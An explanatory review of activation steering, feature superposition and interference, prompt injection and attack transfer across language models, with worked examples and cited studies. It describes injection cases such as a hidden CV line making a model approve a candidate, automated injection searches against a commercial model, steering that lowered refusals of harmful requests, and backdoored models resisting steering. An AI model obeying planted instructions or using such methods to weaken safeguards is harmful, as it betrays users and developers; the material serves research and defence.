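# Robustness of activation steering and interference-based attacks across model architectures and scales

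## What are activation steering, feature interference and prompt injection?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. Feature interference is a side effect of how these models store concepts. The internal codes for two unrelated concepts can overlap, so activating one partly activates the other. In a prompt injection, an attacker influences a model through text alone, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model will process for someone else.

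Researchers study activation steering, feature interference and prompt injection in particular models, often small ones that anyone can download. The practical question is whether their findings hold for models that are larger, come from another company or have a different architecture.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. If "cat" is token 1777, the model looks up that token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, an operation called attention, and transforms the result. After the last layer, the model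 converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It picks a token, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values, observes that editing the stream therefore changes what the model does.

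### Steering by adding a vector

The simplest and most common edit is an addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the later layers receive in place of h. The steering vector is usually a difference of means, which is the difference between the average activation on texts that show a behaviour and the average on texts that show its opposite. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) notes that researchers typically choose the layer by trying candidates on held-out examples.

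In a simplified example where activations have only two numbers, two polite replies give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two rude replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector for politeness is the difference between the means, (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). On a new prompt, the model computes h = (2, 2). With α = 0.5, the later layers receive (2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 2.5). With α = −0.5, they receive (0.5, 1.5), a push towards rudeness.

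The effect of a given α depends on the length of the activations. In the example, the push has a length of about 1.6 and the activation a length of about 2.8, so the edit is large. In a model whose activations were a hundred times longer, the same push would change them very little. Some researchers therefore state steering strength relative to the usual length of the activations.

After the steering vector is added, the remaining layers process the altered activation. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) stresses that one fixed vector can have different effects in different contexts, depending on the activation it is added to and the computation that follows. Braun's review of earlier work supports this, reporting that vectors that work on average have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that strong steering can degrade the text.

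### Other designs

The description so far applies to dense transformers, which use every parameter (every number learned in training) to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that divide some of their parameters into subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the advantage of this design is extra capacity without a matching rise in computation. Steering is more complicated in these models than in dense ones because the router uses the running vector to choose experts, so a steering vector can change which experts process a token.

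State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, replace attention with a state of constant size that the model updates at each token. Earlier text can affect the next word only through that state. Mamba still passes a vector from layer to layer, so the steering formula can be applied to that vector. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) describes hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention blocks with Mamba layers.

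Diffusion language models differ more from the standard design. They start with a masked or scrambled passage and fill it in over several denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. A steering method must therefore specify which denoising steps to intervene at, as well as where in the model. The simple steering methods that *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses for comparison add αv to the hidden vectors at every denoising step.

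### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why adding one vector changes one behaviour is the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and that the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. Braun distinguishes a weak version, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are. In support of the hypothesis, simple classifiers have found single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and moving activations along those directions changes the corresponding behaviour. Evidence against the strong version includes features that lie on curved surfaces, and others where moving outward along an axis leads to a different category instead of more of the same one. Braun concludes that the strong version is almost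 certainly false for transformers. Steering can still work, because it only requires the concept being steered to be roughly a direction.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained very small networks to see what happens when features outnumber dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

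*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates superposition with two features that share one number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is active, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel to zero. If each is independently active on 5% of inputs, this happens on 0.25% of them. If the network reserved the number for the first feature, it would miss the second on 5% of inputs. Sharing therefore causes fewer errors, as long as the features are rare.

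Crowding forces only a small amount of overlap between feature directions. Overlap is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, whose output layer computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A classical result, the Welch bound, implies that with 128,000 directions in that space, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.015 or more in absolute value. Lack of room therefore does not by itself explain a cosine of 0.4 between two unrelated concepts. Overlap that large has to come from the way training arranged the directions.

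A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Shi and colleagues show that such neurons are not proof of interference. If one feature lies along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both. The two directions are still perpendicular, so either feature can change without disturbing the other. Interference is a relation between directions, so counting the concepts that activate a neuron does not measure it.

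Nobody knows a real model's feature directions beforehand, so researchers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained to find them. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction in the decoder, and researchers treat the entry as a feature after looking at the texts that activate it. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with 32,768 entries for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, two small open models. The features are estimates. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE may split one feature into several. More worryingly, they also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

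### The arithmetic of interference

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, each of length one and each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To find out how active feature A is, one projects the activation onto A's direction. Stevinson and colleagues write out what this readout contains:

readout of A = a(A) + Σ a(i) × cos(A, i)

The term a(A) is A's own activation. The interference is the sum, over every other feature i, of i's activation a(i) times the cosine between i's direction and A's.

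Suppose feature A is inactive, feature B is active at strength 2, and the cosine between their directions is 0.6. The readout of A is then 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For example, if A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8), then B at strength 2 produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), whose component along A is 1.2. A later layer that reads along A's direction will register A at 1.2, although nothing in the text relates to A. If the cosine were −0.6, B would contribute −1.2 to the readout and mask A when A was present.

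Steering has the same effect. Adding 2 units of B's direction to any activation raises the readout of A by 1.2, whether or not this is intended. Braun mentions earlier research in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An interference-based attack would deliberately exploit such a link by activating an innocuous concept to change the readout of another.

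The rest of the network determines whether a readout of 1.2 has any effect. Layers contain nonlinear functions that can filter out small values. If the next step filters out everything below 1.5, the interference has no further effect. The direction used to read a feature may also differ from the direction in which the model stored it. Gong and colleagues measure interference by the cosine between two SAE directions. This is a reasonable measure of the potential for one feature to influence another, but actual influence has to be measured in the model's output.

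### Prompt injection and its neighbours

Prompt injection requires no access to activations. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. A database can keep commands apart from data because it handles them differently, but a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Special markers label the parts of the sequence, but the same attention mechanism processes all of them (Hofer, Debenedetti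 and Tramèr, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

Prompt injection is direct when a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions, and indirect when the attacker never talks to the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, because a model may ignore an instruction hidden in a document. Hofer and colleagues therefore check whether the unauthorised action took place, such as whether an email was sent.

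A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules, typically to obtain content its developer has forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that injected text can contain a jailbreak. But resistance to one attack does not imply resistance to the other. Forwarding an email breaks no rule about content, so a model that refuses every dangerous question may still forward an email if a stranger's web page contains an instruction to do so.

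Gong and colleagues use "prompt injection" to mean something different, snippet prepending. They take a short snippet from text that strongly activates one feature and put it in front of an unrelated prompt. Then they measure whether the model's next-word probabilities shift towards a second feature that interferes with the first. For example, a snippet about data types in programming might make place names slightly more likely. The snippet doesn't give the model an instruction or divert it from a task. A shift in probabilities is therefore evidence about interference, but very little evidence about whether a model with access to somebody's inbox would obey a hostile email.

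### Three kinds of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for three different results. In method transfer, the same procedure works after refitting. For example, someone runs the polite and rude replies through a new model, computes a new difference of means from its activations, and finds that steering with it makes the new model politer too. In vector transfer, researchers add the old model's politeness vector to the new model, usually after a learned mapping, because the two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of them. In attack transfer, text that works against one model also works unchanged against another, such as an email that tricks both into forwarding a file.

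*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how much these forms of transfer can differ. Two networks can give identical answers to every input but use different internal coordinates. In a two-dimensional example, the first network represents politeness on its first coordinate and the second network represents it on its second. Any text that fools one network fools the other, so attacks transfer perfectly. The steering method also transfers perfectly, because a difference of means recomputed in the second network gives a working vector along the second coordinate. But the first network's vector, (1, 0), has no effect on politeness in the second network.

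An unmapped vector still transfers poorly when there are more dimensions. If the second network's coordinates are a random rotation of the first's, the best possible push on the first network has, on average, an effect on the second that is about √(2/πH) as large, where H is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is a little over 1 per cent, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. Real models trained on similar data need not be random rotations of each other, and Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal representations can transfer where two models' geometries are closely aligned. In most of their language-model tests, however, vectors optimised to break one model's safeguards failed on other models of the same width.

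An attack text can fail on a new model even when the method of searching for such texts works there. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models did not carry over to OpenAI's GPT-5, but an automated search run against GPT-5 itself succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts. That search needed only black-box access, the ability to send text and see replies, whereas refitting a steering vector needs white-box access to the new model's weights and activations. A steering method that works on ten models once refitted to each may be very useful to the people who run them, but it gives no reason to expect that one unchanged email would work on all ten.

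## How do researchers test whether an intervention transfers?

Researchers test transfer by repeating an intervention on a model other than the one it was developed on and comparing the results. If the intervention is an attack text or a ready-made vector, they use the same text or vector on the new model. To test whether a method transfers, they recompute the vector for the new model but keep the procedure the same, including the number of training examples and the rule for choosing the layer and strength. If they instead adjust the layer by hand until steering works on each new model, they show only that a skilled person can get the method to work there.

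*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of steering methods. It compares steering with prompting and finetuning (further training on examples) in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. It responded to complaints in 2024 by Pres and colleagues and Braun and colleagues that existing benchmarks covered only a few methods at toy scale.

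### Models, concepts and layers

When researchers compare a small model from one company with a large model from another, they cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data or architecture. AxBench makes a cleaner comparison by using two sizes from one family, but this does not show whether the results hold for other families.

The choice of concepts matters as much. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from a list of labels for SAE features. They note that these automatically written labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so a good average score on them may not carry over to a concept like honesty. Choosing concepts by their scores can also distort comparisons between models. If researchers test 100 concepts on one model and try only the ten best on a second, the scores will tend to be lower on the second model even if it is just as easy to steer,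 because some of the ten scored well by luck.

Comparing two models at the same layer number can suggest a difference between them where there is hardly any. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and about halfway through the larger one. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, difference-of-means steering at layer 20 scores 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 in the larger. At layer 31 of the larger model, which is also about three quarters of the way through, it scores 0.158, close to the smaller model's score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two models and used layer 20 in both, because three of the methods were built for that layer. This doesn't affect their comparisons between methods, but their comparisons between the two sizes don't separate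 the effect of size from that of relative depth.

### Steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning, in which steering too weakly changes nothing and steering too strongly degrades the model. In a transfer test, the same steering coefficient α can be strong in one model and weak in another whose activations are longer, so steering appears to fail in the second model. For example, if activations typically have length 40 in the first model and 400 in the second, steering by 20% of that length with a vector of length 1 requires α = 8 in the first and α = 80 in the second.

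Using the same raw steering strength for every model can be reasonable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses α = 3 for all six of its models, with difference-of-means vectors. If these vectors keep their original length, they will tend to be longer in models with longer activations, so some of the scaling happens automatically. But the same α still does not mean the same total change to the activations, because the paper adds vectors at two layers of Qwen3.5-9B and at four layers of Qwen3.5-27B.

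There are several ways to put strengths on a common scale. Wu and colleagues give every vector except one method's a length of 1, then multiply a set of 14 factors by the largest activation of the concept in their data. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods that add vectors with methods that rotate activations, and matches them by angle. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match directions by how much they disturb the model on unrelated prompts. They measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero when the two are identical. For a small push in direction v,

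KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where the matrix F records how sensitive the probabilities are to small movements in each direction. If the sensitivity vᵀFv is four times as high for one direction as for another, half the strength causes the same disturbance. Two vectors of equal length can therefore be very unequal doses. Luo and colleagues adjusted α for every direction until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change. The match depends on the model and on the choice of unrelated prompts, so researchers have to redo it for each new model.

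Many studies try a range of steering strengths and report the best result, which can make an ineffective intervention appear to work. Suppose steering has no effect and the model succeeds on 20% of prompts without it. If a researcher tries 14 strengths, each on a fresh sample of 100 prompts, the best success rate will average about 27%. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the strength for each concept on five instructions and scoring it on another five. The strength of a random baseline vector needs to be chosen the same way, since otherwise the best of 14 results for the real vector is compared with a single result for the random one.

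Even with separate test prompts, the best result from a sweep over strengths measures steering that has been tuned for each concept and model. Fixing the strength in advance is a stricter test, and closer to the situation of a user who has no labelled data for the new model. But if steering fails at that strength, researchers can't tell whether the method doesn't work on the new model or the strength was wrong. Changing the strength may even change what a vector does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers towards four different tasks at four strengths. It is best to report results for both the sweep and the fixed strength.

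### Random directions and ordinary prompts

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change what it writes, so researchers compare a steering vector with random directions, and they need to do so in every model. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations in a completely random plane and found little or no effect in five of six models. Someone who had tested only the sixth model, without this baseline, might have credited the concept with an effect that a random rotation would also produce.

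Luo and colleagues found that steering in random directions can have a substantial effect. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and measured how far the model's scores moved towards the truthful answer. The steering vector moved them by 4.23 on average, while random directions causing the same KL disturbance moved them by 1.12, about a quarter as much. None of the 320 random directions matched the steering vector's effect. Much of that effect therefore depends on the vector's direction.

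The study also used the same data to build a baseline that is harder to beat. When the contrasting texts come in pairs, a difference of means is the average of the differences within the pairs. Randomly swapping the two texts in some of the pairs scrambles the labels and keeps everything else the same. Four of 320 scrambled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector missed the study's strict 1% significance threshold. But scrambling often leaves much of the original direction in place. A quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that beat it had a cosine above 0.8, so this baseline partly compares the real vector with near-copies of itself.

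Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector with 960 other directions for one behaviour at one layer of one model. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect. If other models behave similarly, a vector mapped into a new model could be far from the best direction and still steer well, so successful steering would be weak evidence that the mapping was accurate.

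A method that beats random directions may still not be worth using, because a user could ask for the behaviour in a prompt. AxBench tested this alternative by having another language model write a prompt for each concept, which Wu and colleagues placed before the instruction. The table gives steering scores from 0 to 2. For methods that use a specific layer, the scores are averaged over two layers per model. The last column shows how well each method detected the concept in a text in a separate test, measured as the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

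| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (learned edit to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
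| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference-of-means steering transferred from the smaller model to the larger one with no loss, but prompting improved by half, so steering fell further behind prompting. A study without the prompting baseline would have reported the successful transfer and missed the widening gap.

Newer steering methods score higher than prompting on AxBench's own measure, but Yang and colleagues show that they have worse side effects. The method they call A-PSR, which adjusts the steering strength at every token, raised concept expression in Gemma-2-2B by 1.31 points on a test with 50 concepts, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Every activation steering method they tested that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage, averaged over eleven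 measures of side effects.

The linear probe in the table is a classifier that finds a direction separating texts with a concept from texts without it. It was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A probe can use any direction along which the two groups of texts differ, including one that has little effect on the model's later layers.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar gap when it tested whether steering could disable backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The study covered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a probe, built with six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting such models, worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself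 worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Within a model family, no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every member without breaking the model. A table that gives only the best result for each model can hide that kind of failure.

### What counts as success

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice test usually uses only the model's scores for a few answer letters. In a written answer, the steered model has to produce hundreds of tokens in a row, and each error becomes part of the text it continues from.

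Many steering studies use an even more sensitive measure, the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for the other. Suppose there are two possible answers, and steering moves the truthful one from 3 points behind to 1 point behind. Its probability rises from about 5% to 27%, but the wrong answer is still more likely. Luo and colleagues rebuilt their vectors from a new set of factual claims and tested them on 1,024 further claims in three models. The logit difference moved in the intended direction in Qwen3-14B and in the opposite direction in Gemma-3-27B, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not pass the test. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three, so the method transferred to Qwen as measured by logit difference but not as measured by accuracy.

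Free text is closer to how people use models, but it has to be graded. In AxBench, a language model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which falls if any one of them is low. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Without the relevance and fluency scores, a model that repeated the concept endlessly would get full marks.

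Yang and colleagues fitted difference-of-means steering with English data in Gemma-2-2B, then tested it on prompts in four other languages. Concept expression rose by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring concept expression alone would have suggested perfect transfer.

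Automatic graders also need checking. Luo and colleagues compared theirs with three human raters, and agreement was 0.56 out of a possible 1, below the 0.80 they had required. A vector that makes a model contradict everybody will look truthful if every user in the test is wrong, so they also tested each fact twice, once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. When they scored complete answer choices, steering passed this check in Qwen but failed it in DeepSeek. The human raters, who read free-form answers about 64 facts, reached the opposite verdict. In their ratings, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen.

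Tests of defences against prompt injection have a further requirement, which is to include attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Prompts, averages and independent models

An average can hide harm to individual inputs. Suppose steering improves every answer by 1 point in one model, while in another it improves three quarters of answers by 2 points and worsens the rest by 2. The average improvement is 1 point in both, but only the first model is safe to steer without checking each answer. In the sycophancy test on Qwen3-14B, the average shift was 4.23, but at least seven of the 128 questions moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. A transfer study should therefore report the share of inputs that steering pushes the wrong way in each model.

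Small samples can also make two models look alike. Suppose an attack succeeds on 18% of prompts in one model and 21% in another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). The number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

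where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With p₁ = 0.18 and p₂ = 0.21, this is 7.84 × 0.3135 / 0.0009, or about 2,700 prompts per model. With 100 prompts per model, the second success rate would have to be about 35% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that the attack works equally well on both.

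Using the same prompts in both conditions can considerably reduce the number needed. If a change in steering strength turns 4% of prompts from failures into successes and 1% from successes into failures, the net gain is again 3 points. About 430 prompts are enough to detect this gain, because the other 95% give the same result both times.

Testing more prompts does not make up for testing few models. Models in one family usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training data, so an intervention tends to have similar results on them. For example, Luo and colleagues do not count results from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as independent replications. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With twenty models in four families of five and a correlation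 of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the sample is equivalent to about 6.7 independent models.

In the extreme case, where all members of a family behave alike, twenty models from four families provide only four independent observations. A method with an even chance of working in each family would then work in all twenty models one time in 16. If the models were independent and the method had an even chance of working in each, the probability would be about one in a million.

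## Why might interference between features make attacks possible and transferable?

Two neural networks trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with different internal coordinates, yet an attack on one often works on the other. Stevinson and colleagues propose that this happens because of interference, the overlap between features inside a network. In their account, correlations in the training data influence which features overlap, and the overlaps determine which small changes to the input will fool the network. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar weaknesses. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly, although the network does not. Typically, an image classifier labels a photograph of a truck as a car after faint noise is added.

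The idea that interference makes attacks possible goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose small networks compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends on that feature alone, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small amount of interference. An attacker can exploit this by slightly changing many other features, each in the direction that moves the first feature's reconstruction as desired. For example, if 300 other features have weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a change spread across all 301 features can move the reconstruction √(1 + 300 × 0.01) = 2 times as far as a change of the same length to the first feature alone. On ordinary inputs few of the 300 are active, so the interference stays small. In the paper's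 experiments, attacks could change the input by up to 10% of its average length, and the networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

### The most effective small change

Stevinson and colleagues analyse a network with two linear steps. The encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix Wₑ to give a shorter list of numbers, h = Wₑx. The decoder then gives each class k a score equal to the dot product wₖ · h, where wₖ is the direction in h that counts as evidence for that class.

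Suppose the network correctly assigns an input to class j, and an attacker wants it to answer k. Adding a small change δ to the input changes h by Wₑδ, so k's score gains on j's by

(wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attacker wants the largest gain from a change of limited length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a vector of fixed length has the largest dot product with another vector when both point the same way. The best change is therefore

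δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Inside the network, wₖ − wⱼ is the direction that favours class k over class j. Each input moves h along its own encoder direction. The attacker changes each input in proportion to the dot product of its encoder direction with wₖ − wⱼ. An input unrelated to either class still helps the attacker if its encoder direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ.

For example, take a network that compresses three inputs, one for each of the classes j, k and i, into two numbers. Suppose that each input's encoder direction is the same as its class's decoder direction, and that these are wⱼ = (1, 0), wₖ = (0, 1) and wᵢ = (−0.6, 0.8). Then wₖ − wⱼ = (−1, 1), and the weights in the attack are

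- input j: (1, 0) · (−1, 1) = −1
- input k: (0, 1) · (−1, 1) = 1
- input i: (−0.6, 0.8) · (−1, 1) = 1.4

The unrelated input receives the largest change.

Suppose the right answer is the class with the largest input, and the original inputs are 1 for j and 0 for k and i. Adding 0.26 times the weights changes the inputs to 0.74 for j, 0.26 for k and 0.36 for i, so the right answer is clearly still j. But h is now (0.52, 0.55), so the network scores j at 0.52, k at 0.55 and i at 0.13, and outputs k. If the three directions were perpendicular, which would require three dimensions, the weight on input i would be 0. The attacker could then make the network output k only by raising input k above input j, which would make k the right answer. The change in this example is large because only one input interferes. With hundreds of interfering inputs, each would need to change only a little.

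### Why the same attack might work on another network

The weights in the attack are dot products between directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change their dot products. Rotating the example by 90 degrees gives wⱼ = (0, 1), wₖ = (−1, 0) and wᵢ = (−0.8, −0.6). Then wₖ − wⱼ = (−1, −1), and the weights are again −1, 1 and 1.4, so the best attack on the first network is also the best attack on the second.

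Rotating all of a network's directions doesn't change its output for any input, so rotation alone explains little about why attacks transfer. It is harder to explain why separately trained networks would arrive at the same arrangement. Having the same numbers of features and dimensions doesn't guarantee that they will. Stevinson and colleagues describe two networks where classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the third class lies along (1, 1) in the first network and (1, −1) in the second. An attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the third input in the first network but lowers it sharply in the second.

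One proposed explanation for why different networks arrange features similarly is that correlations in the data limit how features can be arranged. Features that are often active together would often interfere if their directions overlapped, so training tends to make those directions perpendicular. Features that rarely occur together can overlap with little interference. The more correlations in the data, the fewer arrangements work well, and the more likely two networks are to learn the same one.

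### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, as in the example. They recomputed the right answer after each attack and counted only attacks that made the network err without changing the right answer. They found attacks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The cosine similarity between the changes it found and the formula's prediction was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about 0.

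Much of this agreement follows from the design. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of k's lead over j, so an attack that follows gradients should agree with it even if no features overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. Attacks without access to the gradient are a harder test. In the 90-class networks, the cosine was 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from the network's outputs and 0.55 for one that uses no gradients.

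The transfer experiment tests the theory more directly. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data, then tried each network's attacks on the others. To get the similarity in the table, they computed the cosines between each network's class directions, then correlated those cosines across two networks, for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of geometry | Attacks that transferred |
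|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer rose with similarity, as the theory predicts. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarities were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80, so pairwise correlations constrained the geometry of the larger networks less.

Networks with as many dimensions as classes did not need to compress their features. They learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks on them succeeded. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight, though some of that drop may have occurred because near-ties become more likely as the number of classes grows. With four classes per dimension, accuracy under attack was 11.1% in networks with two dimensions and 33.5% in networks with five, so greater width can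 make a network more robust even if its features are just as crowded.

In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Each model had a narrow layer (a bottleneck) just before the class scores. Attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

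For each successful attack, they compared how much the change to the pixels raised or lowered each class's score with how much that class's direction overlapped with wₖ − wⱼ. They left out the original and target classes, whose values follow from the aim of the attack. In one attack that made the classifier mistake a truck for a car, the change also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse, consistent with the overlaps.

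| Width of bottleneck | Correlation between the two lists | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. It also fell in two other kinds of image classifier, from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in MLP-Mixer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 in the vision transformers.

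Some of this trend would probably appear whatever the attack exploited. Any push that favours the target over the original class lies within 90 degrees of wₖ − wⱼ. If such pushes were otherwise random, their average cosine with wₖ − wⱼ would be about 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten, so this rough baseline falls as the bottleneck widens. A correlation of 0.89 is still well above the baseline.

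The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that vulnerability is more than a general loss of capacity. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with accuracy on clean ones, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. But in the same results, cutting the overlap between classes by four fifths hardly made the classifier harder to fool. Overlap in the final layer helps predict an attack's side effects on other classes, but is much less useful for predicting whether the attack succeeds. Interference in earlier layers might still matter, but measuring it would require first finding the features there.

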